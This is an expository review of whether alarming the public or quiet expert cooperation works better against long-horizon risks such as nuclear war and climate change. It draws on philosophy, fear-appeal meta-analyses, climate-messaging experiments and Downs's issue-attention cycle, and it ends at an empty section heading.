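# Fear, activism and quiet cooperation in responses to long-horizon risks

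## What do "politics of fear" and "long-horizon risk" mean?

A long-horizon risk is a danger whose worst harm lies years ahead or has never happened, so people have to act before they have experienced it. Examples include nuclear war between two armed powers, the loss of the ozone layer, severe climate change and, on some accounts, artificial intelligence that its makers can no longer control. Societies usually learn about danger from losses, as when they write a fire code after enough house fires. With a long-horizon risk, the losses may come too late for the lesson to help.

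Someone who wants others to act on such a danger has roughly two options. One is to alarm the public through speeches, films, marches and open letters, and count on frightened voters to press their governments to act. The other is to work out of public view with the people already in charge, by advising a ministry, drafting a standard or meeting foreign experts who share the worry. Many people do some of both, but time and reputation are limited, and the two approaches can interfere with each other. An official may stop taking calls from an adviser who has just accused the ministry on television of risking human survival.

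A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to persuade people to act against it, such as the photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The politics of fear is the deliberate use of public fear to win attention, support or power for a policy, whether or not the danger is real. Commentators accused both candidates in the 2004 American presidential election of practising it, though mostly George W. Bush, as the sociologist Frank Furedi observed in *The politics of fear* (2004).

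Salience means how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, not how worried they say they are when asked. A voter may tell a pollster that nuclear war worries them terribly but rarely think about it otherwise. Policy durability means whether a law, budget or institution keeps its force after the attention that produced it has gone. In *The Politics of Fear*, an essay first written for the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Corey Robin (2014) judged that terrorism had probably stopped being the focus of Americans' daily lives by 2006. The Department of Homeland Security and the Patriot Act, both products of the alarm, were still in place. Quiet technical cooperation is work among experts, officials or companies on standards, testing, monitoring or agreements, without seeking publicity. For example, from 1976, seismologists from both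 sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how a network of stations could detect a hidden nuclear test.

### Warning, tone and channel

"Politics of fear" is an awkward phrase because people use it both to describe and to condemn. Furedi complains in *The Politics Of Fear And The Crisis Of Motivation* that people always treat it as something the other side does. One of his examples is a journal editor who published conference papers on fear, blamed the Bush government for encouraging it, and then wrote that fear has a "positive side" when its object is second-hand smoke or bioengineered food. Fear-mongering is narrower than the politics of fear, and it is the part that deserves blame. It means frightening people more than the evidence supports, or without caring what the evidence supports. A doctor who correctly tells a patient that a tumour will kill her within a year unless a surgeon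 removes it has done nothing wrong, even if the news frightens her badly.

The two can be hard to tell apart even after the event. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent billions repairing software that might misread the new date, and very little broke. In *The market in fear*, Furedi (2005) treats the episode as a society scaring itself. He quotes an industry commentator who suspected a good deal of deception for the sake of consulting fees, but who also thought that many experienced people with nothing to gain sincerely believed in the problem. Yet Furedi also writes of a "need to overhaul and update our computer systems", and much of the money paid for that work. We would expect an uneventful January whether the warning was overblown or was right and people heeded it.

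Another confusion does more damage to the debate. Whether a message is frightening or calm is a question of tone. Whether it goes to the public or to a few people in private is a question of channel. All four combinations exist:

- **Frightening and public:** Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign broadcast a television advertisement in which a small girl counts the petals of a daisy, a launch countdown takes over, and a nuclear explosion fills the screen.
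- **Calm and public:** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, publishes long reports that attach a graded level of confidence to their main findings.
- **Calm and private:** The seismologists in Geneva compared instruments and data.
- **Frightening and private:** In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which said that a single uranium bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port.

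People tend to forget that frightening messages can be private. An acquaintance of Roosevelt took Einstein and Szilard's letter to him in October 1939, and he set up a committee on uranium. Einstein and Szilard had not held a rally or gone to the newspapers. So evidence that frightening messages backfire would not by itself count against public campaigns, which can be calm, and when private diplomacy succeeds, fear may be a large part of the reason.

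### The case that people fear too little

Philosophers were debating fear well before anyone measured the effects of campaigns. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made the best-known case for cultivating it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) reconstructs his argument that modern technology lets people act in ways whose consequences they cannot foresee, and that fear ought to restrain them. The fear on which Thomas Hobbes based his politics, that of one's own violent death, arises by itself when the threat is in view. But hardly anyone feels it on behalf of people not yet born, whose fate they will not share. Jonas concluded that the living have a duty to picture the calamity, using both reason and imagination, and a further duty to let themselves be frightened by it.

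Jonas called this a "heuristics of fear". "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote, so by imagining a ruined earth or a distorted humanity, people discover what they would refuse to lose. His rule for decisions was that nobody may stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole on a gamble, and that because forecasts are uncertain, the prophecy of doom should take priority over the prophecy of bliss. He thought it unjust to mock the alarmists if the disaster never arrives, because "to have been wrong may be their merit".

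The rule is hard to follow because the alternatives to a dangerous course are often dangerous too. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal. In *Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to the precautionary principle, the better-safe-than-sorry rule whose foundations are often credited to Jonas. Risks lie on all sides, so being precautionary about everything would rule out every option, including doing nothing. But the two men disagree less about the gravest dangers than they seem to. Jonas reserved his rule for threats to humanity as a whole, and Sunstein grants in the same article that it makes sense to spend money against a small chance of complete disaster.

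Jonas's politics are harder to defend. He doubted that comfortable voters would ever choose austerity, and he considered whether a well-intentioned tyranny, or a "noble lie" of the kind Plato described, might become necessary. Furedi reads this as contempt for the public. Dinneen more charitably reads the passages about tyranny as warnings that people will need such a government if they don't restrain themselves now. Jonas's hope that the grim truth might inspire "not just the few but eventually the many" supports this reading. But if Jonas chose even his remarks on tyranny for their effect, a reader cannot tell which of his forecasts he believed, and a public that suspects its scientists of doing the same has a reason to discount what they say next.

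Günther Anders, another German philosopher, reached a similar conclusion from the atomic bomb. His central idea, discussed in *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), was the "Promethean gap" between what people can now make and the effects they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Someone who would recoil from killing a handful of people can help to prepare the deaths of a hundred thousand without much thought, partly because modern organisations divide the work so finely that nobody has to consider the whole. Anders called his time an age of inability to fear. In a 1957 essay that Real Life's *Balance of Terrors* revisits, he told readers to "have the courage to be afraid". He also wanted them to "frighten others, too", a line quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024).

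In a passage of that essay reproduced on the website Aphelis, Anders held that the people who control the bomb are as incapable of imagining its effects as everyone else. This bears directly on the choice between public alarm and quiet work, because if he was right, a calm briefing for ministers and generals would not solve the main problem. He and Jonas also disagreed about which dangers escape fear. Jonas thought nuclear war was the easier case, since "naked" fear readily comes to reason's aid there, and worried about slow ruin through consumption and population growth. Anders thought people failed to fear even the bomb.

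Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons for years, wanted people to conquer fear because he thought it degrades them and draws them away from reason. Bousquet makes a more practical objection, that neither Anders nor Karl Jaspers, a philosopher who had called for an "enlightened fear" of the bomb, explained how the fear of many individuals would change what states do. A citizen who feels certain of nuclear death and has no way to prevent it may well become fatalistic. Anders did not expect that. Psychologists have since tested whether fear has this effect, and the answer depends largely on whether people believe they can do anything about the threat.

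### The case that fear serves power or distorts judgement

Robin's objection concerns who uses the fear. Robin (2003), in *Reason to Panic*, defines political fear as either a people's shared apprehension about threats to its safety or a government's intimidation of its own citizens, and he denies that either is a raw emotion. Leaders work through people's judgements, using argument, law and moral education to turn attention to some dangers and away from others. His essay on the aftermath of September 11 argues that a frightened population could just as easily push a government to calm things down, so fear alone cannot explain the policies that followed. "It is politics that produces policies, not fear," Robin writes. Elite interests, institutions and ideologies stand between fear and policy. The Christian Century's *Fear*, a review of his book on the subject, summarises his view that such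 elites and institutions draw purpose and confidence from the fear that a global evil provokes.

His own example supports both sides, though. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and it is hard to imagine the law passing that quickly without them. Public fear may have been needed to pass the law but not to keep it. Knowing who profits from a fear also doesn't settle whether the danger exists. Arms manufacturers profited from the fear of Soviet missiles that did exist.

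Furedi argues that fear has become detached from experience. He thinks fear of a specific threat, such as plague or war, can guide people sensibly. He objects to a market in which "fear entrepreneurs", including politicians, journalists, companies and campaigners, compete to attach a general anxiety to one cause after another. People then come to see themselves as vulnerable and powerless, and politics is reduced to the claim that there is no alternative. He attributes this to a loss of faith in the electorate, saying that fear entrepreneurs have given up on persuading people by argument.

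The sociologist Matthew David, in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, accused Furedi of picking extreme cases to stir up a moral panic about moral panics. That criticism is fair, but a deeper problem is that a test that ties reasonable fear to experience rejects every warning about a danger nobody has yet met, including the correct ones. Furedi's treatment of slow harms illustrates this. In 2005 he took comfort from a report that put deaths from the Chernobyl reactor accident at under 50, and dismissed predictions of thousands to come. The United Nations agencies behind that report projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation. According to *Australian Book Review*, his leading examples of fearmongering include climate change and skin cancer, but the evidence for both dangers is strong.

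Sunstein's case rests on psychology. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) argues that when a possible outcome is dreadful enough, people focus on how bad it would be and stop asking how likely it is. They then overrate the benefits of protective measures and overreact. The remedies proposed in *Laws of Fear* include close attention to costs and benefits, with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. Sunstein would leave much of the weighing to experts whom politicians cannot easily pressure. He does not oppose fear as such, and *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) says that people also neglect serious dangers, which is half of what Jonas and Anders were saying.

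The most searching reply, *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), argues that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, and that this explains disagreements among both experts and the public better than plain irrationality does. If fears express values, letting cost-benefit analysts decide takes a dispute about values away from voters. Sunstein answered that this "cultural cognition" itself results from the limits of human reasoning. He may be right about the psychology, but that would not show that experts should decide which values win. A less friendly critic, reviewing the book in America's *Laws of Fear*, accused him of siding with industry and cited an estimate that industrial toxins kill more than 60,000 Americans a year.

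Sunstein's argument has a further gap when applied to long-horizon risks, because it assumes there is a known probability for people to neglect. Airlines have crash records from which to estimate one, but there is no record of wars between nuclear superpowers, so an expert doing a cost-benefit analysis of preventing such a war has to rely on judgement for its probability. Experts may still judge better than a frightened crowd, but that needs to be shown case by case.

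Much of this disagreement arises because the writers had different dangers in mind. Anders and Jonas worried about harms too large or too slow to picture, and Sunstein about harms that people picture too vividly. It remains an open question whether anyone can raise fear in proportion to a danger and also control what others do with that fear. Governments, for example, may invoke a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures, which scholars of international relations call securitisation.

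### Four outcomes

People who disagree about whether alarm "works" are often talking about different results. A campaign or a quiet negotiation may win attention for a danger, win support for a particular policy, get a government or company to adopt that policy, or bring about a lasting reduction of the danger, which is presumably the ultimate aim. Success at one does not imply success at the next, and quiet cooperation often tries to get a policy adopted without drawing public attention.

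People who pay attention to the same threat may disagree about what to do, so attention doesn't always lead to support for a policy. After September 11, as Robin points out, a Muslim US citizen might well have been more afraid of government surveillance than of another attack. Even when fear is high and most people support a policy, the government may not adopt it. In December 2015, the day after a couple inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the Senate voted down a measure to stop people on terrorist watch lists from buying guns, although large majorities of Americans favoured the idea.

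Adopting a measure can also fail to reduce the danger. In 1928 fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, in which they renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and dozens more soon joined. The pact is still in force, but by the end of 1939 most of the original signatories were at war.

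## Does frightening people change what they think and do?

A citizen who feels certain of nuclear death and powerless to prevent it might join a march, or might stop reading the news. Psychologists have studied how people respond to fear since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on tooth decay and reported that the most gruesome lecture changed dental habits the least. Many later experiments found instead that scarier messages persuaded more people. Most of this work tests health messages about smoking, condoms, sunscreen or breast cancer, and measures what individuals think, intend or do. It therefore bears on whether a campaign can win attention and support, but hardly at all on whether a government then acts.

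### From fear to action, or to denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals succeed in some experiments and backfire in others. The model, which she first set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), describes how people process a warning.

People first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be, which Witte calls severity, and how likely it is to happen to them, which she calls susceptibility. If the danger seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest and the message has no effect. If it seems both serious and likely to affect them, they become afraid, and the fear pushes them to judge efficacy as well. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to take it. When a message covers neither, people rely on past experience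 and existing beliefs.

Witte illustrates the two possible outcomes with skin cancer. Someone who thinks "I'm at risk, but sunscreen works and I can use it" responds with danger control, looking for ways to reduce the danger and packing sunscreen for the beach. Someone who thinks it is already too late may respond with fear control, coping with the fear by refusing to think about skin cancer, playing it down, or deciding that whoever wrote the warning is trying to manipulate them. Angry resistance to being told what to do is a form of fear control known as reactance. Each response tends to make the other less likely. For example, a man who is denying that AIDS threatens him doesn't ask his partner to use condoms.

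Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines which way. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, adds that people weigh the two against each other. More fear produces more action as long as their confidence in the remedy outweighs the threat. Beyond that crossover, which Witte calls the critical point, fear control takes over. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach this point, while people with none reach it immediately. For those in between, a somewhat scarier message helps until the danger suddenly looks insurmountable and they give up.

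The critical point makes the model hard to refute. If a mild warning works and a severe one fails, a researcher can conclude that the audience passed the critical point, and if both work, that it did not. The model makes a firm prediction only when the researcher measures both beliefs before sending the message. Its clearest claim is about the extreme case of a strong threat with no remedy, and this claim has some support. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled the experiments available at the time and found the most behaviour change where a strong fear appeal came with a strong efficacy message, and the most defensive responses where it came with a weak one.

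Witte also applied the model to technological hazards, using the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that laypeople sort hazards by how much they dread them and how unfamiliar they are. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, is an example of high efficacy without fear. In 1988 American health and environmental officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public barely responded, because people assumed their own homes were fine.

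Nuclear fallout, reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology have the opposite problem, in Witte's view, because people dread them and see nothing they can do about them. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments told their citizens that reactors at home were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Most long-horizon risks look more like fallout than radon. So on Witte's account, warnings about them will mostly lead to avoidance unless they also give people something credible to do.

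### The average effect

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, is the largest test of these ideas. It is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study was an experiment that compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none.

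The frightening messages worked modestly, with an average effect of d = 0.29 (margin of error 0.22 to 0.35). The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. At d = 0.29, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message scored above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

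Some accounts give d = 0.27, which comes from Tannenbaum (2015), a dissertation also called *Appealing to Fear*. It used the same samples as the journal article but averaged them on the assumption that every study was estimating a single true effect. The journal article let the true effect differ from study to study, which is more realistic for studies on topics ranging from flossing to drunk driving. The choice makes little practical difference, since d = 0.27 also comes to about 61%.

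The averages varied with what the message contained and what it asked for. The percentages below express each effect as before, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Kind of message | Effect (d) | Share scoring above the comparison average | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 67% | 92 |
| No statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 58% | 154 |
| Recommends a one-off action | 0.43 | 67% | 82 |
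| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 58% | 166 |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 65% | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 59% | 125 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 67% | 20 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 55% | 17 |

Effects were twice as large when messages included a statement about efficacy. They were also twice as large when messages asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a repeated one, such as regular exercise. Messages worked somewhat better with audiences that included more women. However, these comparisons are between different studies, and those that asked for a one-time action may also have involved different dangers or different people. The table therefore doesn't prove that switching to a one-time request would double the effect of a given message.

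Messages that described a terrible outcome without saying that it could happen to the reader improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that stressed both severity and personal risk improved all three. This matters for distant dangers because it is easy to show that a nuclear war or a collapsing ice sheet would be terrible, but much harder to show readers that it will happen to them.

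Janis and Feshbach's result did not hold up as a general rule. In the 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening version did about as well as the middle one (d = −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear is useful up to a point, beyond which adding more neither helps nor harms. With so few samples and such a wide margin, the extra fear could still do moderate harm or moderate good.

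Their most quoted finding is that they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This means only that none of the categories they examined had an average effect reliably below zero. A category can have a positive average even if many of the effects within it are negative. Chance does not explain about 85% of the variation among their samples. If true effects follow a bell curve, a rough calculation from the published figures puts around a quarter of them below zero. Some of that spread must come from weak or inconsistent methods, so the real share may be smaller. Still, the average does not guarantee that a campaigner's particular message will work on a particular audience.

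An old set of experiments in the collection, Smart and Fejer (1974), shows how widely the effects of frightening messages about drugs can vary. Warnings about marijuana slightly reduced users' intention to avoid it (d = −0.17) and had no effect on non-users. A warning about a fictional drug had a very large effect (d = 1.66). Nobody had friends who had taken the fictional drug without harm, and nobody had to give anything up to avoid it. Warnings about unprecedented dangers may also benefit from the audience's lack of reassuring experience, but heeding them usually means giving something up.

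### Is fear useless without efficacy?

The Dutch health psychologists Peters, Ruiter and Kok think that averages like Tannenbaum's conceal the main point. Their 2013 paper, *Threatening communication*, argued that most fear-appeal studies are too poorly designed to test the theory. It included only the six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently, so that some people got both, some got one and some got neither, and that measured what people did instead of what they said they would do.

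In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) and had no detectable effect when efficacy was low. Efficacy changed behaviour only when people felt threatened, but its effect was then much larger (d = 0.71). Telling frightened people what to do thus achieved more than frightening people who already knew. Peters and his co-authors concluded that nobody should use a threatening message until a pilot study has shown that it raises efficacy. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) went further, writing that frightening people into changing their behaviour works only under "specific, rare circumstances".

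*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) lists the seven published replies to that article. According to one of them, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), the article argued that no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people who doubt their ability to change, and that smokers, the usual targets of such messages, doubt their ability to quit.

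Six studies are a thin basis for a rule, and failing to detect an effect in a handful of experiments is weak evidence that there is none. Tannenbaum's finding that messages without efficacy statements still work (d = 0.21) is also weaker evidence against the Dutch group than it seems, because Tannenbaum's team recorded whether the message mentioned efficacy, while Peters and Kok care about whether the audience has it. A film about a car crash need not explain seat belts, because viewers already know that they work and how to fasten one. A message that doesn't mention efficacy may therefore be reaching people who have plenty of it. With an unfamiliar danger, the audience has no such knowledge, so the situation the Dutch group worries about is more likely to arise.

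Individual experiments in Tannenbaum's tables give conflicting results on whether a threat needs an efficacy message to work. Wong and Cappella (2009) showed anti-smoking messages to several hundred smokers. The threatening version had no effect on their intentions when the efficacy content was weak (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (d = 0.81), as Peters and his co-authors would predict. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) urged women to exercise and got their largest effect from a threat with no efficacy message (d = 1.42). When they added only reassurance that the women were able to exercise, the effect disappeared (d = −0.11). With only 40 women in each comparison, chance could explain much of that pattern.

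Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) tested warnings outside the laboratory by putting either graphic pictures or text-only warnings on the cigarette packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group, and 5.7% had gone without cigarettes for at least a week by the end, compared with 3.8%. The trial recorded actual attempts to quit by people whom Kok and his co-authors consider too discouraged to respond. However, the pictures may have worked through disgust as much as fear. Both groups also saw a warning, so the trial didn't measure the effect of having a warning rather than none.

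Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. They pooled effects on intentions and behaviour, but not attitudes, from 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals that told people the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with this message, 0.31 without). This contradicts Witte's model and several others, which hold that a message needs both kinds of information.

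The finding about the remedy is fairly solid, because 81 comparisons included reassurance about the remedy and 60 gave no information about it. The finding about personal ability is much weaker, because only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis, Wurtele and Maddux's small study of exercise, varied self-efficacy on its own. In the rest, researchers usually gave both kinds of reassurance together, which leaves little chance of separating their effects.

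Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that undermined the remedy, for instance by stressing that condoms can fail. In 17 comparisons these messages had a positive average effect (0.23), no lower than that of messages that didn't mention the remedy, although the strong version of the efficacy theory predicts that they would drive people into denial. Messages telling people that the action would be difficult for them had a smaller effect (0.09), which might well be zero. Few researchers have run such experiments, partly because it is hard to justify telling people at risk that nothing will help. The existing evidence doesn't reliably show that discouragement reverses or even weakens the effect of a warning. Bigsby and Albarracín also estimated that 23% of the variation among studies was real, far less than Tannenbaum's estimate, which is another reason to treat one in four as an upper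 guess for the share of true effects below zero.

The two camps have moved closer on practice than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that frightening people who feel unable to act achieves little, and both would include a remedy in the message. They still disagree about whether fear without a remedy does a little good, no good or some harm. This matters little for health campaigns, which can nearly always add a helpline number. It matters more for people who warn about long-horizon risks, because they often have nothing comparable to offer.

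Offering a remedy does not guarantee that a frightening message will change behaviour, either. Vaccination should suit fear appeals well, because the danger is real and the remedy is quick and effective. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally led people to look for information, talk to others, think better of vaccination and intend to have it. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, measured how many people were vaccinated, and it found that adding a frightening message about tetanus to a flipchart did not increase vaccinations. One null result proves little, but it is odd that researchers have published so many studies of vaccination messages and so rarely checked whether people got vaccinated.

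### Dangers that nobody can remove alone

Climate change is a hard case for the efficacy theory because no individual can do much about it. Campaigners can truthfully tell people that condoms will greatly reduce their risk of HIV, but not that driving less will keep their town from flooding. People would need collective efficacy, the belief that a group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, can deal with the problem. This requires more than confidence in a personal precaution, because people must believe that others will act too, that governments will respond and that the response will work. Neither of the big meta-analyses recorded whether messages were designed to instil this belief.

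Witte's model of individual responses to fear fits political problems awkwardly, as her discussion of nuclear power shows. She lists "angry protests" by people living beside a reactor as an example of fear control, alongside denying that an accident could happen. But a resident cannot close a reactor alone, so protest may be the most sensible way to reduce the danger. Researchers who counted anger and protest as defensiveness would record a successful campaign as a failure. Whether such protest helps its cause depends on how the rest of the public and the authorities react.

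The health literature includes a few environmental studies, and their results are not encouraging. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples on environmental and social topics. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 across 11 environmental comparisons with 2,228 people, which means that about 52% of those who saw the frightening message scored above the other group's average. The lower figure leaves out attitudes, so the gap may be because environmental warnings change what people think more than what they intend or do. But the two figures come from different sets of studies, and Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.10 for dental hygiene, where individual action plainly works.

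In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) reported two British studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening pictures caught attention well. But the pictures that most made people feel climate change was important also tended to leave them feeling powerless, and the authors concluded that fear is generally a poor way to get people personally involved. They recommended images that connect with everyday life and concerns. The studies recorded how the pictures made people feel, and someone who feels powerless may still vote for a carbon tax. Even so, Witte's model would predict that a threat without a remedy makes people feel both more concerned and less able to act.

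Campaigners often cite a stronger claim, that dire warnings make people believe less in climate change. It comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They reasoned that many people need to believe the world is fair and orderly, that news of blameless children suffering for other people's emissions threatens this belief, and that the easiest way to protect it is to decide the news is false.

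The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment in which 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. They then read a news article on global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. The students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science, according to the association's shorter summary, *global warming warnings can backfire*.

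However, the two endings differed in more than tone, because the hopeful one contained what the health research calls a statement about response efficacy. Every participant also read one ending or the other, so we can't tell from the results whether the fear did harm or the hope did good. A fairer test of fear would offer the same solutions in an alarming article and a calm one.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* covers the second experiment, which involved 45 people in 15 American cities. Some participants unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to bring to mind the idea of a just world. The others unscrambled sentences suggesting that justice often fails. Everyone then watched an alarming video about the danger to future generations. The first group came out 29% more sceptical about climate change and 21% less willing to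 reduce their carbon footprint. This supports the proposed mechanism, but because both groups saw the video, it doesn't show that the video made anyone more sceptical.

The study is also very small. With 22 or 23 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around d = 0.85 or larger, about three times Tannenbaum's average of 0.29. Detecting an effect of that average size reliably takes nearly 190 people per group. Small studies that do report a clear result tend to overestimate the effect, because only an unusually large difference can be distinguished from chance. Feinberg and Willer's idea may well be right for some audiences, but their two experiments are weak evidence for the general advice that climate campaigners should avoid alarm.

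The best evidence so far comes from a study more than a thousand times as large. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team tested 11 short interventions proposed by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a text of grim facts about the effects of climate change, written to provoke negative emotions. Others made the problem feel closer to home, or asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees.

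Of the 11 interventions, the grim text raised information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Making the problem feel closer raised belief the most (2.3%), and writing the letter raised policy support the most (2.6%). No intervention got people to do more of the tree-planting task, and several got them to do less. Most of the benefits appeared among people who already accepted that climate change is real.

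This tournament casts doubt on both popular positions. Gloomy messages did not turn the public against climate science in the way Feinberg and Willer's work would suggest, but they mainly increased sharing, the easiest form of action. That may help explain why frightening climate material is so common online, since people pass it on whether or not it leads them to do anything else. Sharing helps a campaign that needs attention, but it is a very weak sign of commitment.

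The fall in tree planting is harder to interpret. It might reflect discouragement, as Witte's model would predict, but cheerful and practical interventions did not raise planting either. Participants had already spent time reading or writing before the task, so some may have been bored. Screening rows of numbers is also an odd stand-in for political support, which is what climate campaigners mostly want from the public. Writing a letter to the future, an emotional exercise, did increase that support slightly.

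### One message, one afternoon

These experiments are short. Of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing, 194 measured the effect on the same day as the message, and only 27 waited more than two weeks. Effects in the late group were no smaller on average, which is mildly reassuring. But two or three weeks is very short compared with the decades over which societies have to deal with nuclear weapons or the climate, and a single message is a poor model of a campaign that repeats its warning for years without the disaster happening. People might grow used to such a warning, come to resent it, or gradually absorb it, and a same-day study can't show which.

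Participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, but people outside the laboratory can stop reading, and those most frightened by a warning may be the quickest to do so. Real campaigns also face replies from opponents. A fear appeal about climate change competes with fear appeals about fuel prices and lost jobs, whereas a typical study compares a fear appeal with a milder message, a neutral one or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues expect their results to hold for real campaigns but say that this still needs testing.

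Some features of politics might make fear appeals more effective. Voting, signing a petition and writing to a representative are occasional acts, and fear appeals did better with one-off requests than with repeated ones. Small effects can also matter in a close election or referendum. But one vote almost never decides the result, so a campaigner can seldom promise frightened voters that the recommended action will work, and fear appeals were stronger with that promise in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. Experiments on individuals can't settle which of these considerations matters more, because the outcome depends on how many people act at once and whether anyone organises them.

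There is even less evidence about frightening people in private. Well over half of Tannenbaum's samples consisted of university students, and most of the rest were members of the public, schoolchildren or young people. Unlike most of them, officials and executives can order a test programme, fund a laboratory or open a negotiation, and in Witte's model this ability to act is decisive. If the model is right, alarm should work better on them than on a public that can only worry. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt fits that prediction, because it paired a terrifying possibility with steps the president could take, such as securing a supply of uranium and speeding up experiments. But this is only one case, and leaders can also react to fear by arming their countries, as Roosevelt eventually did.

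## How long does alarm last, and do the laws it produces outlast it?

Most experiments on frightening messages measure the effect the same day, while a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law. Campaigners who rely on alarm therefore have to worry about how much of it will be left when legislators vote, and about what happens to the law once the public has moved on.

### From alarm to boredom

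*Up and down with ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs, is the standard account of how public attention fades. Americans had recently become very interested in pollution, and Downs doubted that the interest would last. He argued that attention to domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle", which depends more on the news media and public boredom than on changes in the problem.

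The cycle has five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often worse than they will ever be again, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event such as a riot brings "alarmed discovery". In America this comes with euphoria, because politicians feel they must promise to solve the problem soon and without changing much else. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from the cars they like to drive. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually entering the second stage. In the fifth, the issue moves into what Downs calls a "twilight realm", where it gets little attention apart from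 occasional revivals of interest.

People who avoid thinking about the danger are doing what Witte calls fear control, though Downs thought the cost of the remedy frightened them as much as the danger did.

Downs wrote that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm "almost always persist" after it fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. The Nixon administration began dismantling the office the year after he wrote this, but Head Start, the preschool programme that the office had launched, moved to another department and still exists.

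*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence and the 1960s for welfare, and the peaks came during or just after the peaks in public concern. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs's claim that alarm has lasting effects. However, the federal government grew through most of those years anyway, and one of the five areas was defence, where the Cold War followed the Second World War, so earlier alarm may not explain all of the increase.

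Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, if the majority or some powerful group profited from its causes, and if it was not exciting to watch. Many long-horizon risks fit this description because they have not yet hurt anyone.

### Attention moves on, but worry stays

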